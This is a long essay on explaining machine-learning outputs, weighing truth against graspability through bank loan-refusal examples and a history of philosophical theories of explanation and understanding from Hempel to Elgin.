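# Truth and graspability in explanation, and why they conflict when we explain machine-learning outputs

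## What an explanation of a model's output has to do

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output answers the question of why the model gave that output for that input. People expect the answer to be true, and they expect whoever receives it to be able to understand and use it. Philosophers of science debated both demands for decades before anyone applied them to machine learning. With large models the two demands conflict, because a complete and true account of how an output arose is far too long for a person to follow.

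Suppose a bank enters a loan applicant's details into a trained model, the model outputs a refusal, and the applicant asks why. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) describes such requests with two standard terms. The *explanandum* is what someone wants explained, here the refusal. The *explanans* is what explains it, such as a missed payment on an earlier loan.

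Factivity is the requirement that an explanation be true. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), calls it an essential feature of explanation in science and applies it to both the explanandum (what is being explained) and the explanans (what explains it). If the model approved the application and a loan officer then turned it down, the bank has no rejection by the model to explain. If the model did reject the application, but the bank cites a missed payment that had no effect on the output, the explanans is false, even if it sounds sensible.

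Grasp is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic, who can anticipate how a change in one part of an engine will affect the others, even in an unfamiliar engine. Believing a true sentence about engines isn't enough to give someone that ability. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, adds that people should be able to teach grasp, acquire it and check it in one another, which distinguishes it from the mere feeling of having understood. An applicant who grasps the refusal can say what would have happened with a higher income, or without the missed payment.

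Lenders in the United States already work under both demands. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notices they must send, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Bureau also considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

A bank that has to fit a long explanation into a four-line letter can use abstraction, which means leaving facts out without saying anything false. For example, it can name the missed payment and omit the other entries on the form. The bank can also use idealization, which means deliberately distorting the facts to make them easier to grasp or calculate with. It idealizes if it writes as though a missed payment lowered every applicant's score by the same amount, when it knows that the amount varies.

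### What a trained model is

Developers build a lender's model from records of past borrowers. Each record has inputs (income, length of residence, missed payments) and an output (whether the borrower repaid). The developers want a function from inputs to outputs that also predicts well for people outside the records. The model computes this function using adjustable numbers called parameters. An optimization procedure changes the parameters to bring the predictions as close as it can to the recorded outcomes, and the developers then test the model on records they held back.

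Nothing in this procedure requires a parameter to correspond to a ground for lending. In the simplest models it comes close to doing so anyway. A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where the Xs are the inputs, β is a fixed starting value and each weight w sets how strongly one input counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank starts every applicant at 20 points, adds 3 for each year at the current address and half a point for each thousand of income, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and lends at 50 points. An applicant with four years at the address, an income of 40,000 and one missed payment gets 20 + 12 + 20 − 15 = 37. Here the parameter −15 can pass for a reason as it stands. A missed payment costs 15 points, whoever the applicant is and whatever else is on the form, and without it this applicant would have had 52 points and the loan.

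Räz attributes the readability of linear models to the fact that each weight has its own meaning, the contributions are added together, and the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. A deep neural network, which stacks many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step after each, lacks these properties. A parameter in a middle layer multiplies a number that already blends many inputs, and its effect on the output depends on the other parameters, of which there may be millions. Anyone can read off its value and so state something true about the model, but the value doesn't show whether the parameter counted for or against the applicant. Räz accepts that linear models may also become hard to grasp as a whole as the number of inputs grows.

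### Räz's argument for the tension

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz starts from the idea that explanations serve a psychological purpose, so people must be able to grasp them, if necessary after scientific training or with guidance. Explanations also rest on facts, at least to some extent, so they cannot be just a feeling. He takes these two requirements from earlier work by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Räz does not count an account as an explanation unless it sufficiently meets both.

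Räz then considers the most factive answer the bank could in principle give, which is a complete history of the refusal, including the entire model, the training process, the training data, and how each of these came about. All of it would be true, but Räz denies that it would explain anything, because nobody could grasp it.

European judges have reached a similar conclusion about a smaller set of documents. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to a case note from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, the Administrative Court of Vienna held that the customer should receive at least the data that went into the assessment, the mathematical formula behind the score and the concrete values. The Vienna court also asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. According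 to that court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that a detailed step-by-step account is not enough either. Although the judges were interpreting a data protection law rather than defending a theory of explanation, they rejected the complete history for the same reason as Räz.

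The explainer therefore has to leave out some facts or average over them, and many are irrelevant to the question anyway. Which ones are irrelevant depends on what the applicant wants to know, and Räz shows that "why was I refused?" can mean several things. One applicant may want to know which data the bank used, perhaps because an entry is wrong. Another may want to know the smallest change that would have turned the refusal into an approval. A third may want to know why the bank uses this model at all, when a different one might have approved the loan. Narrow questions allow short answers, but an applicant who learns only which change would have led to approval learns nothing about the choice of model, which may be the thing to challenge.

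Even the relevant facts can be too many to grasp. Räz argues that explainers then usually have to use idealizations, which he wants them to label as such, and that every idealization compromises factivity. He concludes that a good explanation needs both factivity and graspability, and that the two are in tension.

### The step from omission to distortion

The argument depends on that last step. If the bank only leaves facts out, the applicant can still have an explanation that is both factive and short. Truth and graspability conflict only when omission cannot make the explanation simple enough for a person to grasp. Räz says this is usually the case but does not prove it. The same distinction between omission and falsehood appears in Zerilli's remark, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, that explainable AI has had to put interpretability ahead of completeness "and even realism".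 Giving up realism goes further than giving up completeness, because it makes part of the explanation false.

For the invented points system above, omission is enough. CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a notice. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfall. With invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

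| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| Income | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −6 | −8 |

The largest shortfall is in missed payments (9 points) when the comparison is with applicants who just passed, and in length of residence (12 points) when it is with all applicants. A letter with room for only one reason would therefore include a different reason under each method. Both letters would be true, so truth alone does not determine which facts to leave out.

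Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, but a deep network has no such scores. In a network, a missed payment might lower the applicant's score by 15 points at an income of 40,000, by 2 points at 90,000, and by 30 points for someone who has just moved house. A form with thirty yes-or-no entries allows more than a billion applications, and the effect of one entry can in principle vary across all of them. A bank idealizes if it writes "a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points", but listing every exception would bring it back toward the complete history. "A missed payment lowers the score by 9 points on average" may be true of applicants as a group, but it misinforms an applicant who reads it as a statement about their own case.

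The bank can still be truthful and brief by running the model again on an altered form and writing, "Without the missed payment, and with everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan." That sentence is true however complicated the network is, and the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested information of roughly this sort. Formal methods go further and aim at a guarantee. In an abductive explanation, one kind of formal explanation, the aim is to guarantee that a set of the applicant's entries is sufficient for the refusal, whatever the other entries are. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) contrasts formal methods with surrogate models, simpler models that imitate a complex one and mostly lack rigorous assurances.

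These statements are true, but they give the applicant only a limited grasp of the model. The sentence about the missed payment answers one what-if question and doesn't show what a higher income would have done. The guaranteed set of entries may include most of the form. The tension Räz describes therefore looks mild for an applicant with one narrow question and severe for one who wants to know how the model treats people in general. Räz's claim is probably too strong if it is applied to every request for an explanation.

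Omission can also mislead. Räz points out that a layperson may be misled by a simplified sketch if they don't know how it departs from the full story, but spelling out the departures brings back the overload that the sketch was meant to prevent. He suggests having an expert guide the layperson through the differences that matter for that person's purposes, though this costs much more than a standard letter.

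The bank might also avoid the problem by using a smaller model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites research in which simple, interpretable classifiers performed competitively for credit scoring, so the bank may have no good reason to use an opaque model to assess the loan applicant.

### Justification, and knowledge about borrowers

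Someone who asks why the bank refused a loan often also wants to know whether the refusal was right, which a true explanation need not settle. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with creditworthiness. And a good reason to refuse does not explain the refusal if it played no part in the decision. When an application passes the scoring system but then fails a loan officer's review, the reasons the lender discloses must come from the review.

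The same commentary sets a fairly low standard for graspability. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. An applicant who gets the shorter phrase has a true explanans but cannot tell from it whether a longer residence would have helped.

Understanding a model, its training or the function it computes also differs from using the model to understand what the data came from, in this case borrowers and their defaults. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the first does not guarantee the second. A bank that learns what its model relies on may therefore be wrong to think it has learned something about borrowers. In their account, an explanation approximates a model,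 and the model approximates a phenomenon. Checks of reliability compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and checks of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Neither comparison includes the causal or mechanistic structure of the phenomenon, so even perfect scores on both cannot establish a claim about that structure.

Suppose the bank's model predicted every default correctly, and a faithful explanation showed that it relied on the age of the applicant's car. Repair bills might push people into default, or people with old cars might have less in savings. The predictions and the explanation would be the same either way, so the bank would have to study borrowers to find out whether old cars lead to defaults. Oh and Jin grant that a lender who only wants predictions doesn't need to find out. They also allow that the explanation's finding could become a hypothesis worth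 testing, provided something outside the model supports it, such as prior theory or evidence from comparable cases.

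## How grasping was shut out of the theory of explanation and came back, 1948 to 2017

The leading theory of explanation in the philosophy of science after the Second World War required explanations to be true but did not require that anyone be able to grasp them. Its founders deliberately left the audience out because they distrusted the feeling of having understood. Philosophers took about fifty years to bring grasping back into the theory of explanation, and by then most of its defenders thought of it as an ability.

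### Explanation as a deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out what philosophers now call the deductive-nomological (D-N) model ("nomological" means "to do with laws"). In this model, an explanation is a deductive argument. Its conclusion is the explanandum, and its premises, which together form the explanans, describe particular circumstances and state general laws.

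Their first example is a mercury thermometer that someone dips quickly into hot water. The mercury column drops for a moment and then climbs fast. Written out step by step, the explanation is roughly this:

1. The thermometer is a glass tube with mercury in part of it (circumstance).
2. It has just gone into hot water (circumstance).
3. Glass and mercury expand as they get warmer (law).
4. Mercury expands considerably more than glass (law).
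5. Glass conducts heat poorly (law).
6. Therefore the column first drops and then rises.

The glass warms and expands first, which makes more room inside the tube, so the mercury sinks. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass has, and the column climbs.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law that the deduction needs. (Without the fifth line above, the glass and the mercury might warm up together, and nobody could deduce the initial drop.) It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by observation or experiment. Finally, the premises must be true.

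Hempel and Oppenheim considered weakening the last condition, so that the premises would only need strong support from the available evidence rather than be true. Under that version, an account that fitted everything known in 1850 and failed in 1900 would have been a correct explanation for fifty years and then stopped being one. They thought it more natural to say that it had never been correct, although people once had good reason to believe it. This is a strict form of factivity, under which a false account explains nothing, even if the evidence once supported it.

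They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. Anyone who had known the premises about the thermometer beforehand could have predicted how the column would move. By this standard "the car turned over because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

None of the four conditions mentions a reader. Suppose someone writes down the whole function that the bank's neural network computes, with its millions of parameters, and adds the applicant's entries. The refusal follows by arithmetic, anyone with access can test the premises by running the model, and the premises are true. Hempel and Oppenheim had laws of nature in mind, and a function that holds for one bank's software is a poor substitute for a law. But if we accept the substitute, this enormous calculation meets their conditions for a sound explanation.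 Räz therefore cannot use the D-N model to reject a complete history of the refusal.

### Hempel's case against the feeling of understanding

Hempel and Oppenheim took up understanding while discussing biology. When people hear that a butterfly has its colouring to hide from birds, they tend to feel that they understand, because they know purposes from their own lives. Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished this "feeling of empathic familiarity" from theoretical understanding, which for them meant showing that a phenomenon is a special case of some general regularity.

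Hempel and Oppenheim argued that familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound explanation. Everyone has watched things fall, but far fewer people are familiar with the law of gravitation, which explains why things fall. Some biologists explained living processes by an "entelechy", or vital force. The metaphor sounds familiar, but they supplied no laws about the force and no way to test for it.

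Hempel and Oppenheim's best example comes from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. After months of heavy bombing, the people of a town might lose all morale, or they might become defiant. We can easily put ourselves in their place and see why they would react either way. If both outcomes feel equally understandable, that feeling can't help explain why one of them happened. Hempel and Oppenheim added that what people find familiar varies by person and period, so it can't be a standard for judging explanations.

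Hempel still held this view in 1966. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he granted that a bad answer can resolve someone's perplexity and give them a sense of understanding, but he wanted scientific explanations to be objectively testable.

These are good arguments against relying on a feeling. They are much weaker against the car mechanic's kind of grasp, which shows in correct predictions that anyone can check, whether or not the mechanic feels confident. Hempel and Oppenheim also valued prediction highly, but they asked only whether the premises allow a prediction, not whether a given person could make it.

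Hempel may not have excluded understanding as thoroughly as most of his readers think. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, collects passages in which Hempel describes understanding as the goal of explanation, and finds three claims in his work that seem to clash. They are that a good explanation is one that provides understanding, that whether a person understands something through an explanation depends on their beliefs and abilities, and that whether an explanation is good doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or abilities. Hu proposes judging explanations by what they would do for ideal scientists. These scientists can all tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows and apply the laws in other contexts, so an explanation that works for one of them works for all.

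Hu admits that Hempel never argued this way. The proposal also does little for real audiences. If only ideal scientists have to grasp an explanation, the requirement rules out almost nothing, because a sufficiently ideal scientist could follow the millions of multiplications in the bank's network.

### Friedman's reply

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, agreed with Hempel that philosophers should look for an objective notion of explanation, but disagreed that this was a reason to ignore understanding. Hempel had called understanding "pragmatic", and Friedman pointed out that this can mean either that something concerns people's thoughts and attitudes or that it varies from person to person. Rational belief is pragmatic only in the first sense. A belief is a state of mind, but evidence that makes it rational to believe a sentence does so for everyone.

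Knowledge is also a psychological notion, because knowing something requires believing it, but few people conclude that knowledge is subjective. Friedman saw no reason why understanding couldn't be objective in the same way, with what counts as comprehensible staying constant for a large class of people.

Friedman then argued that the D-N model doesn't account for where understanding comes from. Hempel had suggested that an explanation gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected. But a falling barometer, together with the regularity that storms follow falling barometers, gives excellent grounds for expecting a storm without explaining why it came. Similarly, doctors can predict measles from the small spots that appear in the mouth beforehand, but the spots don't explain the disease. According to Friedman, Hempel accepted these counterexamples. If so, the D-N conditions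 are at best necessary but not sufficient for explaining a particular event.

Friedman didn't think familiarity could supply understanding. People are familiar with their radios and refrigerators, but few understand why these appliances behave as they do. He proposed that science increases understanding through unification, which reduces the number of separate facts people have to accept without further explanation. Newton did this when he derived the motion of the planets and the fall of a stone from the same few laws. Philip Kitcher later developed the idea, while Eric Barnes rejected it as a false account of where understanding comes from. Even if Friedman was right, unification describes how a body of theory fits together, not what a person must be able to do with the theory to understand it.

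The older attitude lasted in some departments. *What's a SOU worth* (2010), a University of Pittsburgh account of a talk given that year, recalls that the philosopher Wesley Salmon made a point of ridding new students of the illusion that explanation is merely psychological.

### Van Fraassen and the person who asks

Bas van Fraassen brought the audience back into the theory of explanation in a different way. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and held that three things, rather than the question's wording, determine what the questioner is asking. The topic is the fact to be explained, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, such as the bank approving the loan or offering a smaller one. The relevance relation determines what sort of factor would count as an answer.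 For example, a loan applicant may want to know which entries on the form led to the refusal, while a historian of banking may want to know which events led the bank to adopt its lending policy.

The context of the question supplies all three, so the same facts can explain an event in one conversation but not in another. This accounts well for Räz's observation that "why was I refused?" can be several different questions.

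Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no restriction on the relevance relation, so almost anything could explain anything. In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than on some other date, and takes astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth could then qualify as an answer.

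Requiring truth doesn't solve the problem, because every statement about the stars in this example may be true. A bank that could choose its own relevance relation could cite an applicant's star sign to explain a refusal, and the date of birth could be correct. Kitcher and Salmon's objection shows that people's interests can't determine what makes an answer correct, though it doesn't refute van Fraassen's other point, that interests help determine which question people are asking. Whether the applicant's birthday made a difference to the model's output depends on the model, not on what the applicant or the bank finds relevant.

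### The sense of understanding as a bad witness

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) renewed Hempel's suspicion with evidence from psychology. He observed that both scientists and laypeople treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. The feeling makes an explanation seem plausible and leads people to accept it, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be good.

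Trout attributed the feeling in part to two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once you know how something turned out, that you could have seen it coming. It would explain why either outcome seems obvious after the fact in Zilsel's example of the bombed town. Trout also thought that what he called counterfeit understanding had been common in the history of science.

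In the same year the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. The experimenters first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener. For each of four items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account. At the end they rated their understanding again.

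Participants rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain the items than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil also repeated the experiment with other kinds of knowledge, including national capitals, the plots of films and procedures such as cooking pasta. People overestimated their knowledge less in these areas than with mechanisms. General overconfidence would have inflated all the ratings alike, so something about causal mechanisms in particular leads people to think they know more than they do.

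One possible reason is that people confuse two kinds of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "how does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. That person wants to know which buttons to press and doesn't care about short-range radio waves. When a psychologist asks how a device's parts work, someone who can operate the device may instead answer the easier question of how to use it. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also feel that they know whatever they could easily look up.

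The illusion extends beyond untrained adults. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) tested children from kindergarten to fourth grade, and other researchers have reported the illusion in experts. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Petri Ylikoski argued that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that it also affects scientific research.

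It is less clear why the ratings fall. Participants may discover gaps in their knowledge of the zipper when they try to write down how it works, but that can't be the only reason. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so part of the drop may reflect a more general loss of confidence.

Even so, the experiments help to separate the feeling of understanding from the ability to use that understanding, which Hempel's critics and defenders had often confused. The participants' first impressions of their own understanding were unreliable, and they became more modest when they had to produce an explanation. Trout was right to distrust the feeling, but an attempt to use the explanation provides different evidence, which other people can check.

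### Grasp as something a person can do

In his 2004 reply to Trout, Henk de Regt agreed that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. But he denied that philosophers should therefore drop the notion of understanding, and defended a conception of it that depends on what people can do in their circumstances. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout complained that de Regt had fundamentally misread him as dismissing understanding altogether.

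De Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory counts as intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. In the kinetic theory of gases, for example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container makes the molecules move faster and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. The physicist can see this without calculating how much it rises.

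Under this criterion, intelligibility depends on people's skills and training, so it varies between individuals and periods, as Hempel said understanding does. This variation is much less worrying than variation in a feeling, because an examiner can test whether somebody has the skill. By this criterion, a deep neural network is unintelligible even to its builders if they have to run it to find out what it will output for a slightly different loan application.

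James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) supplied a natural way to test such skills. For Woodward, an explanation has to provide answers to what-if questions, which ask what would have happened if someone had intervened to change one factor. The barometer reading doesn't explain the storm, because no storm would have followed if someone had pushed the needle down by hand. The fall in air pressure does help to explain it, because there would probably have been no storm if the pressure had stayed high. Woodward placed this requirement on the explanation itself, while others turned it into a requirement that the person be able to give the answers.

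Stephen Grimm's version uses a dependence map, on which each point stands for something that can take different values and arrows show what depends on what. For the storm, arrows would run from air pressure to the barometer and to the weather, with none from the barometer to the weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm holds that someone can agree that such a map is correct without understanding what it shows. To understand it, the person must also be able to change a value in their head and follow the arrows to see what else changes and what stays the same.

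In work from 2016, Alison Hills calls the relevant ability cognitive control and divides it into several abilities. A person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, give the reason when they hear the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Hills gives a moral example. Someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how the second claim supports the first. That person couldn't say whether the same reason applies to lending money to a wealthy friend.

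Most of this work concerns *understanding-why*, or understanding why one particular thing is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes it from *objectual understanding*, or understanding a whole subject or system, such as politics or the presidency. An applicant who wants to know about one refusal needs understanding-why. A regulator who wants to know how the bank's model treats people in general needs objectual understanding, and has to be able to answer many more what-if questions.

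Michael Strevens holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. By requiring a correct explanation, he keeps Hempel's demand for truth, although he and de Regt disagree about how far false theories and idealizations can give understanding. His formula leaves open what grasping is. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), Strevens suggests that it is an ability to recognise things. A person grasps a property such as being an insect to the extent that they can recognise insects, and grasps an explanation to the extent that they can recognise its components and how they fit together. On this view, a biologist can understand insects well without knowing how philosophers would define them.

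### Whether the ability is anything more than knowledge

Many philosophers think we can explain understanding without appealing to special abilities. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces this view back to Aristotle. On this view, to understand why your eyes are watering is to know why they are watering, which is to know that they are watering because you are chopping onions. Hannon calls this the dominant position in the philosophy of science and counts Woodward among its supporters.

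Kareem Khalifa is one of its main recent defenders. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, reports that Khalifa identifies the fullest understanding of a phenomenon with knowing the best explanation of it, and treats lesser degrees of understanding as approximations to that. Khalifa doesn't deny that people who understand things have abilities, but calls these abilities "especially unspecial". He thinks the ordinary scientific practice of testing explanations and discarding the ones that fail accounts for whatever abilities understanding involves.

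Emily Sullivan argues that even the simplest knowledge includes an ability to respond correctly when things change. A person knows that a traffic light is red, she points out, only if they would also have got the colour right had it been green. If she is right, the fact that understanding involves abilities doesn't distinguish it from knowledge.

Hills has tried to separate understanding why from knowing why with an example. Suppose you read a good history book and work out why Napoleon was a great general, and you can explain why similar commanders were great as well. A teacher you regard as extremely trustworthy then tells you that Napoleon wasn't a great general. The teacher is wrong and speaks only from an irrational dislike, but you don't know this and ignore the remark. Hills says that you still understand why Napoleon was great, since you have all the required abilities, but that you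 no longer know why he was, because you have disregarded what looked like good evidence that he wasn't. Hannon finds it at least as natural to say that you only think you understand, and notes that Hills herself concedes that it sounds odd to tell someone "you understand why but you do not know why".

The case doesn't settle much, since it depends on how people prefer to use two ordinary words. A better test would be to take someone who clearly has the knowledge and check whether anything is still missing. Strevens describes such a person, a student in a first physics course who has to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope.

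To add numbers for illustration, suppose the block weighs 10 newtons and the slope is at 30 degrees. Gravity pulls the block straight down. The block presses against the slope with the part of that force at right angles to the surface, which is 10 × cos 30°, or about 8.7 newtons. By Newton's third law, the slope pushes back equally hard. Adding gravity and this push leaves a force of 10 × sin 30°, or 5 newtons, along the slope, which is why the block moves in that direction.

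Beginners find the force from the slope puzzling because a slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. Strevens's student has learned by rote to draw the arrow for this force and answers every exam question about slopes correctly. The student believes the correct explanation, has excellent grounds for the belief, and holds it securely. Strevens concludes that the student knows the explanation without fully grasping it.

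What-if questions show what the student lacks if they differ enough from the original problem. If the examiner changes the slope to 60 degrees, the student puts the new angle into the formula and correctly gets about 8.7 newtons along the slope. But if the examiner leans a ladder against a wall and asks which forces act on it, the student can't use the rote method to answer. Strevens observes that beginners in this position tend to leave forces out, or to add arrows almost at random until the sum looks plausible.

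Khalifa could reply that the student knows too little. The student hasn't learned that any rigid surface pushes back on whatever presses against it, and accepts the explanation on a teacher's word, whereas a scientist would have compared it with alternatives. Sullivan's point about traffic lights applies too. If the student's answers are right for slopes and wrong for ladders, then they don't reliably match where the forces are, and the student knows less than Strevens suggests.

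This reply works up to a point, but a student can also memorise the missing general rule and fail to use it. Strevens gives a second example of this, in which a biology student is learning the term "effective population", a corrected population size that biologists put into simplified models. The student can recite the definition but has no idea what to do with it in a problem. The same could happen with each further sentence that Khalifa might ask a student to know. At some point the student has to be able to apply what they know, and knowing more sentences won't guarantee that.

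The defenders of knowledge can still say that a person who can't apply a rule doesn't really know it. But then they have built the ability into knowledge, and they disagree with the ability accounts about little more than which word to use. Strevens himself warns against insisting on a sharp line between the two approaches. The ability accounts are better guides to testing whether somebody has understood, because an examiner who only asks students to repeat the explanation will also pass those who don't grasp it.

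How much ability someone needs depends on the purpose. Baumberger notes that nearly everyone in this debate agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and thinks many disputes about what it strictly requires would matter less if philosophers took this seriously. The rote student understands a little about why the block slides, which may be enough for a quiz, but an engineer who designs scaffolding needs to understand much more.

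### Whether one person can give another understanding

Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge or an ability affects what an explainer can achieve by telling people things. You can often pass on knowledge in a sentence. If a passenger tells you that the next train leaves at 4:15, you now know it too. But a description isn't enough to teach someone to swim, and Hills argues that understanding is also much harder to pass on than knowledge, because abilities in general are.

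Grimm is more optimistic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a friend arrives late and says "traffic", you understand at once why. Grimm and others think this works because you already know how traffic holds people up and could easily say what would have happened if your friend had set out earlier or taken the train.

In a lender's letter, "missed payment" may work much as "traffic" does, at least for an applicant who knows how lenders regard missed payments.

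## Whether understanding requires truth, from 2003 onwards

Suppose the friend who blamed traffic for being late had really overslept. You could still say what would have happened on clear roads, but you would be wrong, because your friend would have been late anyway. Most people would say that you only thought you understood. Factivists, the philosophers who hold that understanding requires truth, argue from examples like this one. Their opponents point to physicists and biologists, who seem to understand a great deal using assumptions they know are false.

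### The case for requiring truth

In Duncan Pritchard's example, faulty wiring burns down your house, but you believe an arsonist did it. Pritchard thinks you clearly don't understand why the house burned down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most authors agree with him about understanding-why. One exception is Baker, who held that understanding why something happened involves knowing what it is and making reasonable sense of it. This account may be too permissive. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who thinks he is psychic, sees a stranger trip and concludes that he caused the fall. His family and friends humour him, so he has some evidence for his powers. The fall makes sense to him, but hardly anyone would say he understands why it happened.

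It is harder to settle whether objectual understanding (of a whole subject) requires truth. The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig's *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) did much to start this debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification. He also described understanding as the result of long efforts to acquire knowledge. If a coherent hallucination could count as understanding, it would be hard to see why anyone should value understanding so highly.

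But a factivist can't reasonably require everything a person believes about a subject to be true. By that standard, a leading historian of the French Revolution who had the date of one minor decree wrong would not understand the Revolution. Kvanvig therefore held the moderate view that the central propositions must be true but some peripheral ones may be false.

Carter and Gordon call the view at the opposite extreme weak factivity. On this view, someone can understand a subject even if none of their beliefs about it are true. They find it implicit in Linda Zagzebski's work. Her example is the rule that a body falling in a vacuum near the earth gains 32 feet per second of speed every second. The rule leaves out the pull of everything except the earth, so it isn't strictly true, but Zagzebski thinks that people with limited minds understand more by believing it than by struggling with the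 full account.

Carter and Gordon see several very serious problems with weak factivity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who says after a bad grade, "I thought I understood this subject". This remark is hard to make sense of if understanding never depends on getting the subject right. Weak factivity also allows two people to understand a subject equally well while each denies everything the other believes about it. Zagzebski's example is much less extreme, since her rule is very nearly true.

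### Which propositions are central

The moderate view is only as clear as the line between central and peripheral propositions, which Kvanvig himself conceded is vague. Doyle, Egan and colleagues complain in *Non-Factive Understanding* that this vagueness makes the view almost impossible to refute. Whenever an opponent finds a falsehood that helps scientists understand something, a defender can call it peripheral.

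Catherine Elgin, the best-known critic of factivity, gives two examples in which a false belief is central to what someone thinks about a subject. A second grader believes that humans descended from apes. Biologists say that humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that wasn't, strictly speaking, an ape. The child's belief is false, but it is much better than believing that humans didn't evolve. In the second example, Copernicus put the earth on a circular orbit around the sun. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers now speak only of how the two bodies move relative to each other. Elgin holds that each step improved people's understanding of the planets, although the central claim was false at the start and nobody thinks that science has reached the final truth.

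Moti Mizrahi tried to sharpen the line between central and peripheral propositions with boundary conditions, which state where a model holds. The ideal gas law, for example, holds at fairly low pressure and high temperature. He proposed that once scientists state these conditions, they either discard a model's idealizations or can treat them as approximately true within those limits. Doyle and colleagues reply that a proposition that hardly ever applies looks peripheral, however clearly its conditions are stated. They also suspect that "central" will end up meaning whatever has to be true for the moderate view to survive.

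A different proposed test is whether somebody who understands something with the help of a falsehood would understand it better after dropping the falsehood or replacing it with something more accurate. If so, the falsehood was only a step towards better understanding, and a moderate factivist can accept it. If the more accurate replacement would bring no improvement, understanding doesn't always follow truth.

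By this test, Elgin's two examples do little to weaken the moderate view. The child would understand evolution better with the biologists' version, and Copernicus would have understood the planets better with Kepler's ellipses. Both examples still show that someone can understand a subject to some degree while being wrong about its central claims, so a factivist has to accept that understanding comes in degrees. For a stronger objection, critics of factivity need a falsehood that scientists keep even after they have something more accurate.

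### Elgin's felicitous falsehoods

Elgin thinks that science is full of what she calls felicitous falsehoods in *True Enough*, the title of both a 2004 paper and a 2017 book. They are inaccurate in ways that don't interfere with their purpose, which is to bring out features that the real things share with the simplified picture. Such a falsehood is "true enough" if its distance from the truth doesn't matter for the use someone is making of it. Elgin expects scientists to replace today's idealizations with other idealizations, because eliminating them isn't a goal of science. Gordon (2019) points out in *Elgin on understanding* that Elgin also thinks grasping a subject takes a certain kind of know-how.

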